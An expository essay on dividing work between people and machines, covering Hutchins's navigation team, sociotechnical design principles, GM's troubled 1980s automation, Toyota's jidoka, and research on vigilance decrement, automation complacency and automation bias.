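The teams also handled delays differently. Men with fixed jobs tried to clear any delay within the shift that inherited it to avoid passing it on, while the rotating team was content to spread the work over two or three shifts. Passing trouble to the next shift therefore hurt the conventional face only because the men who received it had no say in it and those who caused it had no reason to care.

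### Losing the gyrocompass

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, went to sea on several US Navy ships to study how teams navigate from the bridge. *Cognition in the Wild* begins with the USS *Palau* returning to San Diego through a narrow channel at about 10 knots, or just over 300 metres a minute. Hutchins also recounts there that on an earlier voyage he logged 61 engine and helm orders in the 75 minutes it took to bring a ship in.

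Near land, the team fixes the ship's position repeatedly. Crew members on each side of the bridge sight landmarks and call in their bearings. A recorder writes the bearings down, and a plotter draws each one as a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross. In normal conditions the gyrocompass feeds the sights, so the bearings are measured from true north and the plotter can draw them straight away.

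An engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass. Without it, the sights gave only the angle between the landmark and the ship's bow, and the team had to work out the true direction from the magnetic compass:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Deviation is the compass error that the ship's own iron causes, and it changes with the heading. Variation is the local difference between magnetic and true north. Errors to the east count as positive and errors to the west as negative.

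In an invented example, the compass reads 340°, deviation is 2° east, variation is 14° east, and a lighthouse lies 30° to the right of the bow. These add up to 386°, and subtracting 360° gives a true bearing of 026°. Leaving out the deviation would put the line 2° off, or about 65 metres at a distance of one nautical mile.

A fix from three landmarks takes nine additions if the team starts each sum from scratch. It takes five if one person works out the ship's true heading once (two additions) and someone else adds it to each of the three relative bearings, provided the ship holds its heading while the crew take the sights. So the order of the sums and who does them affect how quickly the team can produce a position.

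In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) describes the team's work as rather chaotic at first, as they tried different ways of ordering the calculation and sharing it out. They then settled into a stable arrangement, which Hutchins thought was just the kind one would hope a designer could produce. Some of this arrangement came from people deliberately thinking about the problem, but in his account the division of the mental work did not. Each man adjusted to the demands immediately in front of him, such as what his neighbour had just handed him, and the adjustments added up to a new organisation. The team brought the ship safely to anchor.

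Hutchins went further and argued that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. In other words, the team was already using the pattern before anyone could have described it. That is plausible for people exchanging numbers under pressure, and his detailed record of the team is better evidence than their later recollections would have been. But a record of speech and action wouldn't show a plan that somebody had formed silently. This was also a single incident that ended well, so hindsight may make it look better than it was.

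### What the navigators had

The navigators could see and hear each other's work because they were a few steps apart, passed numbers aloud, and combined everyone's arithmetic on one chart. A mistake was likely to show up quickly, because lines drawn from wrong bearings usually fail to meet at a point. *Robust Embodied Navigation*, a later analysis of Hutchins's video recordings, hypothesizes that the team's ability to adapt also depended partly on how navigators use their bodies in the work.

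They also knew each other's jobs. Navy navigation staff work their way up through progressively harder roles, according to the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, so senior members can advise the people below them and do their tasks. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, describes how this shared knowledge makes the team robust when one part of it fails. In the harbour, a man could take over part of someone else's calculation without having to be taught what the numbers meant.

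The team also had time for several attempts. Position fixing repeats every few minutes, so they could try one way of sharing the sums, find it slow, and try another on the next round. They may also have had a back-up. A mariner who watched this work on US Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 writes, in a forum thread on *The Technology of Team Navigation*, that a second team elsewhere in the ship plotted its position by radar at the same time, both for comparison and in case the first team failed. When a team has only one attempt, as when a collision is seconds away, it has no chance to search for a good arrangement.

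The conventional miners had neither of the first two advantages. Men on successive shifts seldom saw each other at work, and each did only one main task. They had far more time than the navigators, but although the longwall ran daily for years, its division of labour never corrected itself. Repetition only helps people who can notice that something is wrong and are free to change it. On the conventional face, a group that finished early couldn't start the next stage because that work belonged to another group, and the pay system rewarded people for leaving things as they were.

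The navigators' task could also be divided in more workable ways than the miners' could, which gave the team a better chance of finding a good division of labour without planning it. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the navigators could split the sum in many ways, as long as somebody included every term. A mining cycle has one physical order, since nobody can move a conveyor through coal that hasn't been cleared.

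So planning does not clearly distinguish the two cases. The conventional longwall had a detailed plan for each task but not for how the tasks fitted together. The navigators had no plan for sharing out this sum, but the Navy had planned almost everything that let them improvise one, including the career ladder, the fixed routine and the common chart. Composite working combined the two approaches, with management and the union negotiating the agreement and the miners deciding among themselves who did what.

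### Rules for designing work

The Tavistock researchers called a workplace a sociotechnical system, meaning that its people and equipment affect each other so much that a designer has to fit them together. In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the institute, condensed their writings into nine principles. Three ideas from this tradition are most relevant to dividing work between people and machines.

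Designers should consider the whole task before dividing it into jobs. In Trist's 1981 account, the basic unit is a set of activities that makes up a functioning whole, and single jobs come afterwards. Each member of the group needs several skills, which Trist, following Fred Emery, calls redundancy of functions. The alternative is redundancy of parts, where each person does one job and the organisation keeps spare people. A spare filler can replace a missing filler, but someone who can fill, pull and drill can help wherever the cycle is stuck. Training people this widely costs money, and a firm whose work seldom goes wrong may not recover the cost.

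Cherns used the term "variance" for an unplanned departure from how a process should run. Psych Safety's *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* states the rule that the people who first meet a variance should control it, as close as possible to its origin, instead of sending it up the hierarchy. Toyota applies the same idea by stopping the production line when a fault appears. The conventional longwall broke this rule because only management could act when a cycle fell behind.

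The two composite teams, however, complicate the rule that problems should be handled where they arise. The men who insisted on clearing every delay within their own shift followed the rule more literally than the rotating team did, and they had more absence. The rule works better if "where they arise" means the group responsible for the whole task, not whoever happens to be there.

The third idea is minimal critical specification, which means that designers should specify only what is essential and leave the method to the people doing the work. According to STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD*, the aim is to keep options open for future workers and contingencies. For the navigators, the essentials were to include every term in the sum and to use the heading from the moment the bearing was taken. A procedure that also fixed who added which numbers might have helped them start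 sooner, but it could have failed if one of the named people was missing or overloaded.

Cherns drew his rules from experience, and nobody tested them one at a time in the mines. The Durham evidence supports them as a package, together with the change in pay, and Cherns included a principle that support systems such as pay should fit the way the work is organised. In 1986 critics within the field, including Calvin Pava, complained that the approach relied too much on standard answers such as the semi-autonomous group. A group that runs its own affairs suited a coal face where 41 men could learn most of each other's jobs, but it is less obviously right for a plant with two people on duty.

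Minimal specification can also look like leftover allocation, because both leave people with work that nobody has described in detail. But composite miners had a whole task, the skills for it and the authority to rearrange it, while an operator left with whatever the controller can't handle may have none of these. Working out what is essential to specify also takes close knowledge of the job, which designers and managers may lack. The managers of the conventional longwall didn't realise how much made work there was until researchers showed them the figures.

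## Automating work that is not yet understood: car plants

On the Durham coal face, managers did not understand how the stages of the work affected each other, and the miners made up for it by shovelling coal that other men had left. In the 1980s General Motors (GM), then the world's largest car maker, automated much of its welding, painting and parts handling with robots and computers that its engineers did not yet know how to run together. Unlike the miners, the robots could not make up for gaps in the plan.

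Japanese companies were winning American buyers with small, reliable, cheap cars. Roger Smith, who became GM's chairman in 1981, thought the problem was mainly labour costs, according to the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. Armstrong and Shah write in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* that he returned from a visit to a Toyota factory determined to automate. GM had 302 robots in 1980 and wanted 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Weber's *GM Centennial* (2008).

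### The Hamtramck plant

GM's showpiece was a plant on the border between Detroit and the small city of Hamtramck, which opened in 1985 to build Cadillacs and other luxury cars. GM planned to make 60 cars an hour there with 260 robots and 4,500 workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985). With about 17 workers to each robot, the plant would still depend on people. The University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, which appears to be a student project, also lists 50 automated guided vehicles and gives the plant's cost as $500 million. These small driverless trucks followed cables under the floor and brought parts to the robots and workers.

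In the plant's first years, robots smashed cars, sprayed paint where they shouldn't and fitted the wrong equipment, and the guided vehicles often broke down, according to the University of Texas' *Results*, which relies on a 1991 article in *The Economist*. A year after opening, the plant was still running at half its capacity. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*, drawing on the car industry analyst Maryann Keller's 1989 book *Rude Awakening*, reports that lines stood still for hours while technicians debugged software, and that body parts ended up on the wrong cars because computers sent wrong instructions.

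These accounts are second-hand, but reporting from the time supports them. In late 1986 The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that two new GM plants, one in Detroit and one in its suburbs, employed substantially more people than many older factories and were less productive. "The software has been a problem," Smith admitted. GM had planned to build its next family cars without a moving assembly line, using guided vehicles to carry each body between independent work stations. As the launch approached, its engineers were still fixing faults in the computers and vehicles, so GM went back to a conventional line.

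The best-known story about Hamtramck is that its paint robots painted each other. IndustryWeek repeats it as something Keller saw, and Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* takes it from another book, *Comeback*. In a comment on the blog, an engineer who had worked closely with the plant in the late 1980s wasn't sure whether the story was an urban legend, and thought some spray might have landed on other robots. The story is best treated as an anecdote, but the output figures show that the plant was in trouble whether or not it is true.

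The plant's monitoring equipment didn't help much either. According to *Results*, workers had no time to read all the data the computers generated, so they could not adjust the robots soon enough. Weber counts 2,000 programmable devices at the plant, including the robots. If each had reported one reading a minute (an invented rate), the crew would have received 120,000 readings an hour, or 2,000 for every car at the planned speed. To use them, someone had to know already which readings indicated a fault, what limits to set, and which adjustment would correct it. People learn this by running a process until they know how it fails, and Hamtramck's process was new.

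GM now wants software to do more of this sorting. *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* (Weber, 2026) reports that engineers at the Hamtramck plant, which GM has renamed Factory Zero, are trying out a system that checks every weld on every car body. Inspectors used to check four parts a shift. GM claims the system helps workers spot problems early.

Hamtramck did improve. Larry Tibbitts, its manager, remembered that removing unproved and misapplied technology raised output, though he gave more credit to involving the employees. From 1989 assemblers could try out new designs early in a special section of the plant, and almost 300 changes to two new Cadillac models followed. IndustryWeek, which gave the plant an award in 1991, reports a 73 per cent fall in defects per car since 1986 and a 65 per cent improvement in productivity. Those figures are measured against a terrible year. Taylor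 (1992) wrote in *Can GM Remodel Itself?* that the plant had run at little more than half its capacity since it opened, though weak sales could account for some of that.

### What the spending totals cover

Published totals for GM's programme run from about $40 billion to $90 billion, and none covers automation alone. Weber's $40 billion covers a capital spending programme that included whole new factories. The $45 billion in many accounts probably comes from F. Alan Smith, GM's finance chief. Tuck School of Business quotes him as saying in 1986 that GM had spent that much "on the automotive business" since 1980. Two later accounts take the figure from Keller's book but describe it differently. Quartz's *GM's decline truly began with its quest to turn people into machines* calls it capital investment, while Helper and Henderson's *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline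 of General Motors* (2014) calls it spending on acquisitions and automation.

Taylor's article for *Fortune* gives the $90 billion as spending on new plants, equipment and acquisitions over the whole decade, with $77 billion of it for plants and equipment. The $77 billion is consistent with the finance chief's figures, since his $45 billion and the $34.7 billion he said GM planned to spend from 1986 to 1989 add up to $79.7 billion. Lean Blog repeats the $90 billion as if GM had spent it all on automation.

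Tuck School of Business says that most of the capital spending went on factory automation, but the spending included computer services, microelectronics and systems engineering. The robots can't have cost more than a small part of any of these totals. At an assumed $200,000 each, installed, all 14,000 robots in GM's plan would have cost $2.8 billion.

### Toyota's management in an old GM plant

During the same years, one of the best plants making cars for GM used fairly little new technology. GM and Toyota set up a joint company, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), in a factory that GM had closed at Fremont, California. Toyota managed the plant and designed the car, and the first one came off the line in December 1984. Under GM, unexcused absence at Fremont had often exceeded 20 per cent, and the plant had a backlog of more than 1,000 worker grievances. Toyota nevertheless agreed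 to rehire the union's entire leadership, and 99 per cent of the first assembly workers had worked there for GM, according to Helper and Henderson.

The best-known productivity figures come from a worldwide study of car plants by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990). A standard set of assembly work took 19 hours per car at NUMMI, 16 at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan and 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. NUMMI and Takaoka each had 45 assembly defects per 100 cars, and Framingham had about three times as many. NUMMI also did better on GM's own quality scores. According to the journalist Paul Ingrassia, quoted in Quartz, most GM factories would celebrate reaching 120 out of 145, but NUMMI's cars averaged at least 15 points more.

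Comparing NUMMI with Hamtramck doesn't isolate the effect of automation. NUMMI began with one small car that Toyota already knew how to make, and most of its parts came from Japan. Hamtramck was launching several luxury models with new machinery. The Fremont workers' record is better evidence, because many of the same people did much better under a different system.

GM had trouble copying that system. Helper and Henderson cite a story from Jeffrey Liker, a professor who consulted for GM, about a vice president who told a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and copy everything at another plant. The manager knew that he couldn't photograph the workers' motivation or their relations with management. GM introduced some of NUMMI's practices at its plant in Van Nuys, also in California, but that plant improved much less and GM soon closed it.

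### Jidoka

Under Toyota's rule for stopping work, called jidoka, a machine stops itself when it detects something abnormal, and a worker who sees something abnormal can stop the line. The idea goes back to an automatic loom developed in the 1920s by Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded the car company. The loom stopped when a thread broke rather than continuing to make spoiled cloth, so one weaver could look after many looms and go only to those that had stopped.

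On an assembly line, each worker can pull a cord called the andon cord. The first pull calls for help, and if the problem remains, the worker can pull again to stop the whole line.

| Task | When a machine detects the fault | When a worker sees the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The machine compares a reading with a limit that people have set | The worker notices anything that looks wrong |
| Stopping | The machine stops itself | The worker calls for help, then stops the line if necessary |
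| Finding the cause | People | The worker, with help from a supervisor or teammates |
| Restarting | People, once they have corrected the fault | People, once they have corrected the fault |

This is explicit function allocation, and unlike a list of abilities, it covers what happens when something goes wrong. The machine stops before it hands over, so people don't have to diagnose the fault while production continues. However, a machine can detect only the faults that somebody thought to define, so the worker's cord matters, and a machine can't protect a process that nobody understands.

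Stopping the line can cost up to $10,000 a minute in lost profit for a popular model, according to Helper and Henderson. Suppose a badly adjusted robot damages every car, each repair costs $500, and the line makes one car a minute. At that rate of lost profit, a five-minute stop costs $50,000, as much as repairing 100 minutes' worth of cars. Stopping would cost more than it saved if someone would have corrected the robot within an hour and a half anyway. It would be worth the cost if the fault might otherwise go unnoticed all day, reach customers, or come back every week until somebody found the cause.

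A worker at the station can't do this calculation, and managers can't write down in advance every case in which to pull the cord. Helper and Henderson therefore describe the arrangement as a relational contract, an agreement that depends on judgment and lasts because both sides value the future relationship. Neither side can fully specify it beforehand or prove it in court afterwards. A worker can break it by pulling the cord to get a rest, and a supervisor can break it by punishing people who pull it for good reason. Some GM factories installed the same equipment as NUMMI, but workers got yelled at when they pulled the cord, so they didn't really have the authority to use it.

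### Evidence from many plants

In the MIT study, Womack and colleagues estimated that automation accounted for about a third of the differences in productivity between plants. More automated plants tended to need fewer hours per car, but among plants with similar amounts of automation, the best needed far fewer hours than the worst.

John Paul MacDuffie, who worked on the same research programme, studied how plants organised their work in *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance* (1995). He used a 1989–90 survey of 62 assembly plants and allowed for differences in automation, among other things. Plants with team-based work, extensive training, pay that depended partly on performance, and small stocks of parts had higher productivity and quality than traditional mass-production plants. The combined effect of these practices was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

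These practices depend on each other. When a plant keeps few spare parts, a fault at one station soon stops the next, so people notice it quickly. That helps only if the workers have the training and authority to fix it. Otherwise the plant just stops more often, which may be one reason Van Nuys gained little from adopting a few of NUMMI's methods.

As with any comparison between plants, good management may explain both the practices and the results. It is also odd that other plants were slow to adopt the practices if they were so valuable. Helper and Henderson cite later surveys by MacDuffie and colleagues that found only slow progress towards Toyota's system between 1986 and 1993.

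Helper and Henderson attribute GM's delay first to its long success, which led managers to deny the Japanese threat for more than a decade. Managers then took years to understand what Toyota was doing, and when they did, they struggled to win the trust of workers and suppliers. In 1984, for example, GM said it wanted teams and joint problem solving, but a leaked internal memo then suggested that it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. In 1990 Helper visited a GM parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, where workers had responded to training with many suggestions and carefully completed quality charts. Managers had assigned nobody to answer the suggestions or examine the charts, and the workers soon gave up. The monitoring computers at Hamtramck had also recorded faults that nobody had the job of acting on.

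### Other explanations for GM's trouble

The Tuck School of Business mainly blames Roger Smith and GM's board. Internal reports showed by 1985 that four years of heavy spending had not reduced the Japanese cost advantage, yet the board kept approving more spending. Helper and Henderson doubt that GM was simply badly managed, because business magazines at the time ranked Smith among the country's best executives. Those rankings are weak evidence of good management, since much of the praise was for the modernisation programme itself. NUMMI is a better test, and its results suggest that management was at fault.

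Labour relations also mattered, as GM had already seen at Lordstown, Ohio, where it opened a heavily automated line with 26 robots in 1970. Managers laid off workers, including many quality inspectors whom they expected computers to replace, and raised the line speed to 100 cars an hour, which left 36 seconds for each job. Workers went on strike in 1972, and Quartz argues that many of the faulty cars blamed on sabotage came from people who hadn't had time to finish. The rehired workers at Fremont showed that GM could have improved relations with its workforce, but it usually didn't.

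The design of the cars made automation harder. Taylor writes that GM, unlike Honda, failed to design new models that robots could assemble easily. The bumper system on the 1990 Cadillac Seville needed 217 fasteners, and the 1992 version needed only 34, a reduction that required no robots. The engineer who commented on Lean Blog recalled a day fitting air-conditioning compressors at Hamtramck. On one engine, assemblers could attach the hoses before installing the compressor, but the other engine left no room for this, so they had to attach them afterwards. He couldn't keep up on the second engine, and warranty records later showed three times as many leaks from it. A designer who had tried the job might well have spotted the problem.

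GM also moved too fast, according to the University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*, which contrasts it with Ford and Chrysler, both close to bankruptcy in the early 1980s and forced to automate more cautiously. In a passage reproduced by Lean Blog, *Comeback* recounts that Susumu Uchikawa, a Toyota adviser, warned that GM was overloading Hamtramck with untested automation and a new workforce. This explanation comes closest to automating work before understanding it, because when everything is new at once, engineers can't easily tell whether a bad weld comes from the robot, the software, the part or the worker who loaded it.

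The number of robots explains much less. Buick City, a rebuilt GM complex in Flint, Michigan, had 250 of them, almost as many as Hamtramck, and also started badly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Buick Sets Pace for General Motors* reports that it averaged 10 cars an hour in its first three months, 64 below capacity. A union official dated its recovery to April 1987, when the plant went down to one shift and changed how people worked together. In 1999 it won an award from the survey firm J.D. Power for the highest quality of any car plant in the world.

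Hamtramck later had more than 1,100 robots, over four times as many as when it opened. Automotive Design & Production reports that the plant needed 43.1 hours to build a car in 1999 and 30.4 in 2001, after GM introduced a production system with standardised work, error-proofing and andon cords. By then GM's managers described the robots as aids to the operator. In *Rosie the Robot* (2018), Hamilton recalls Guy Briggs, a senior GM executive, saying in 2003 that the company had spent the 1980s "counting robots".

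### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla took over the Fremont factory after NUMMI closed in 2010. It wanted its Model 3 production line to be far more automated than those at other car plants, and planned to make 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017. It made about 2,400 in the whole last quarter of that year.

In April 2018 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the company had automated too much, called this his own mistake, and said that people were underrated. He told CBS that month that Tesla had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it did not work. In its May letter to shareholders, the company said it was temporarily cutting back automation and using semi-automated or manual steps in some places, but still intended to automate fully later. At the end of June it made just over 5,000 Model 3s in a week, partly on an extra assembly line in a large tent outside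 the factory.

Musk later gave an example of automating a step without understanding it. In a 2021 interview with the YouTube channel Everyday Astronaut, he described a robot that placed fibreglass mats on battery packs and held up production. He had tried to improve the robot, speed it up and use less glue before he asked what the mats were for. The battery team thought they reduced noise, and the noise team thought they prevented fires. Tesla found no difference in noise when it tested without the mats, so it dropped them.

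The Tesla case is a useful test because the company had advantages that GM lacked, such as newer robots, better software and a single new model to build. But the evidence is one company's account of its own recovery, and Tesla also added workers and another line, so the gain in output can't all have come from removing automation.

### Stable first, then automatic

These cases support making a process stable and understood before automating it, and leaving the authority to stop it with the people who see the faults. A process is stable when it gives the same result from one car to the next, within known limits. It is understood when the people running it can list its common faults and explain how to detect and handle each one. The designer can then use that list to decide when the machine should stop. Workers need a way to stop it for faults that aren't on the list, and managers have to accept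 that some stops will be unnecessary.

Some work is too fast, too precise or too dangerous for a firm to learn by doing it by hand, but the firm can still try the machinery on a small scale first. GM built the Vanguard axle plant in Saginaw, Michigan, to test its most advanced ideas. But Vanguard began making axles in the autumn of 1986, a year after Hamtramck opened, so its lessons came too late for the larger plant.

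Several things changed at once in the cases above, so they don't show how much a firm gains from this order alone. The evidence for giving workers authority to stop the line is somewhat better, because some GM plants installed the cord without giving that authority and gained little. Stopping also has to be safe. Workers can stop a car line while they look for a fault, but a ship in a narrow channel keeps moving, and its officers may have to find the fault while the autopilot is still steering.

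## Why people are poor monitors of reliable machines

A ship's officers can't look for a fault until one of them notices that something is wrong. People are poor at noticing this when a machine seldom fails, and researchers have named three of the ways they fail to notice.

Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. A radar observer who can spot a faint echo in the first ten minutes may miss the same echo an hour later. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. An operator busy with a broken pump may check an automatic tank controller once a shift, although its record of faults justifies a check every hour. This can happen even when the operator is wide awake. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves relative to other evidence. For example,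 an operator may open a valve on the controller's recommendation although a separate gauge shows that the tank is nearly full. People who review the output of AI systems can make the same mistake.

A single accident can fit all three descriptions. In *Mission Impossible?*, Leachman (2015) describes a commercial jet that crashed on landing in San Francisco after slowing to an unsafe speed that nobody in the cockpit noticed in time. To tell which description applied, an investigator would need to know how long the pilots had been watching, what else they were doing, and what the other instruments showed.

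### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were extensively trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, records that the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem and that the psychologist Norman Mackworth responded with the first systematic laboratory experiments.

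Mackworth had British servicemen watch a clock-like device for two hours. Its pointer moved in single steps, and they had to report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. In later experiments with many kinds of task, the fall was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15.

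After the 10 per cent fall, the servicemen still detected most of the signals, but a ship's officer on a four-hour watch would spend most of it at the lower rate. The decline also depends on the task. When Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their detection declined from the first signal. Jack Adams and his colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, though their observers missed many signals throughout.

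An observer can miss a signal because they can't tell it from the background, or because they want stronger evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory measures these separately. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well the observer can tell signals from background. The criterion, written *β*, is how many times likelier the observer's impression must be under a signal than under background alone before they say yes. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best criterion:

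best *β* = [P(N) ÷ P(S)] × [V(CR) + C(FA)] ÷ [V(H) + C(M)]

P(N) and P(S) are the probabilities that an event is only background or a signal. V(CR) and V(H) are the values of correctly staying silent and correctly reporting, and C(FA) and C(M) are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Suppose one event in 1,000 is a signal and all four values and costs are equal. The observer should then report a signal only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely under a signal as under background alone. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm and correct answers have no value, the best *β* drops from 999 to about 1, and the observer should report any event that looks even slightly more like a signal than background.

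In many experiments, false alarms fell along with detections, and the observers' criterion rose while their sensitivity hardly changed. They seem to have learned how rare the signals were and become stricter about reporting them, which is optimal according to the formula. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, sensitivity drops only in very demanding conditions, such as faint signals or a fast stream of events. Gawron cites Goodenough and Metz, who thought the decrement was a loss of sensitivity, and concludes that the research has not clearly separated the rival theories.

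The remedy for missed signals depends on their cause. If tired observers can no longer see the signal, they need a rest or a clearer display. If they have become too strict about what counts as a signal, it may be enough to correct their expectation of how often signals come or to make misses matter more to them. Training can shape that expectation from the start. Newly trained operators show a larger decrement than experienced ones, although they seem more motivated. This may be because instructors show them many signals in a short time and they expect the same at work. Gawron reports that making signals rare in training reduces the decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals detected more signals afterwards. Both findings could be true if training with frequent signals helps people detect more at first but makes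 their performance decline faster.

### An experiment on complacency

Mackworth's servicemen had nothing to do but watch one thing. Most operators have other work, and a machine that does part of the job frees them to attend to the rest. Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America tested how this affects operators' monitoring. They described the experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a short report for the US Navy (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published a journal article on it in 1993.

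Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 did two tasks by hand in a simple flight simulation, keeping a target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks. At the same time, a computer monitored four gauges for malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, in which a pointer drifted away from its usual position. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

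For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) for half of this group and 9 of every 16 (56.25 per cent) for the other half. For the other group, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The computer therefore missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block in both groups. For the last two of the twelve blocks, the researchers turned off the computer's fault detection without changing the other tasks. They had told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but had also warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they must catch whatever it missed.

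The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the group with varying reliability caught more of the computer's failures. Its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. When the computer stopped detecting anything, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

The failure rate itself seemed to matter little. Within the constant group, people whose computer failed seven times in ten minutes did no better than people whose computer failed twice. Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who meet a device in the same form each time settle on an opinion of it early and stop reconsidering it. It is harder to settle on an opinion of a computer whose performance keeps changing. The effect also occurred only when people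 had other work to do. In the journal article, Parasuraman and colleagues report that people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or not.

The experiment differed from a real workplace in other ways. The computer failed between 12 and 42 times an hour, which a real plant would not accept. Faults that participants missed disappeared after ten seconds without consequence, so people who missed many had little chance to find out. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is at least 99 per cent reliable. That is plausible, but they tested reliability only up to 87.5 per cent.

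Other researchers soon treated the result as established. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) includes the basic complacency effect and the effect of varying reliability among the benchmark findings that its simulation of human performance reproduces. Reproducing a result in a simulation doesn't test it on new people, however, and the complacency explanation has met a serious challenge. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out how often an ideal participant would look at each part of a flight simulation of this kind. The best pattern of looking is the same whatever the computer's reliability. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation looked around less efficiently than the ideal, but they became more efficient with time. If complacency had caused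 their poor detection, their monitoring should have got worse as they came to trust the computer.

The evidence that people miss more failures of a steady machine while busy with something else is stronger than the evidence that growing trust is the reason. Eye-tracking studies can help separate the effect from this explanation, because a participant may look at a gauge without noticing that it has drifted.

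### The impossible task

Bainbridge had argued ten years earlier that monitoring would fail for reasons beyond attention. She began with Mackworth's finding that even a highly motivated person can watch for only about half an hour when very little happens on a display, so an automatic alarm has to watch for unlikely faults. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and people don't watch equipment closely once it has worked well for a long time. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a log to make them look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

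Monitoring a control computer would be a problem even for a person who never tired. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A firm installs the computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. Nobody can then repeat those decisions in real time to check that the computer is following its rules, so an operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the firm bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should be preferred when the two disagree.

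Suppose a computer gets 95 of every 100 yes-or-no decisions right, its operator would get 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree 23 times, and the computer will be right in 19 of those cases. An operator who always insists on their own answer lowers the system's accuracy to 80 per cent. One who always gives way leaves it at 95 per cent, so the check adds nothing. The operator can improve on the computer only by having some idea of which four disagreements it got wrong. If the operator gave way in one of those four cases, an investigator would probably call it automation bias, even though always giving way produces fewer errors than always insisting.

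Bainbridge's argument is strongest where a decision is fast and nobody can judge it by its result, and weaker where a result is easier to check than to produce. For example, an operator who could never work out the best settings for a furnace can still see that it is overheating.

But results can also mislead, because an automatic controller may hide a failure by compensating for it. For example, suppose a tank needs 60 litres a minute to stay at its set level, and its supply valve can deliver 100. A leak starts and grows by 5 litres a minute every hour. The controller keeps opening the valve further, so the level stays constant for eight hours, until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. An operator who checked only the level each hour would have found nothing wrong while there was still time to fix the leak.

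Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual movements of this kind themselves and, when they fail, to fail obviously. She also argued that where a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if a less transparent method is technically more efficient. This gives up some of the benefit that justified using the computer. In a tribute to Bainbridge subtitled "Still Unresolved After All These Years", Strauch counted the monitoring problem among the issues that remained.

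### When it makes sense not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected instead to the word "complacent" itself. They wrote in 2000 that using it blames the operator for missing a signal, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance quotes the passage in its article *Complacency*. In the study that Leachman reports, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and Jonathan Schooler of the University of California, Santa Barbara, likewise attribute lapses in the cockpit to the nature of the monitoring task.

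Moray and Inagaki also thought that people can be right to check a reliable machine only rarely. Checking takes time from other work, so how often a person should check depends on how often the machine fails and how serious a failure would be. Even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes miss a failure, so one missed failure doesn't show that the person checked too seldom.

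Suppose an operator can check a machine once an hour. Each check takes 1 minute, and a missed failure causes a loss of 10,000 minutes. If the machine fails once in 2,000 hours, an hourly check prevents an average loss of 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5 minutes, so it is well worth making. If the machine fails once in 50,000 hours, the check prevents an average loss of only 0.2 minutes, which is less than the time it takes. The break-even point is one failure in 10,000 hours.

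| Real failure rate | Average loss that one check prevents | Gain after the cost of the check | Chance that an operator sees no failure in a year of 1,800 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2,000 hours | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 41% |
| One in 10,000 hours | 1 minute | 0 | 84% |
| One in 50,000 hours | 0.2 minutes | −0.8 minutes | 96% |

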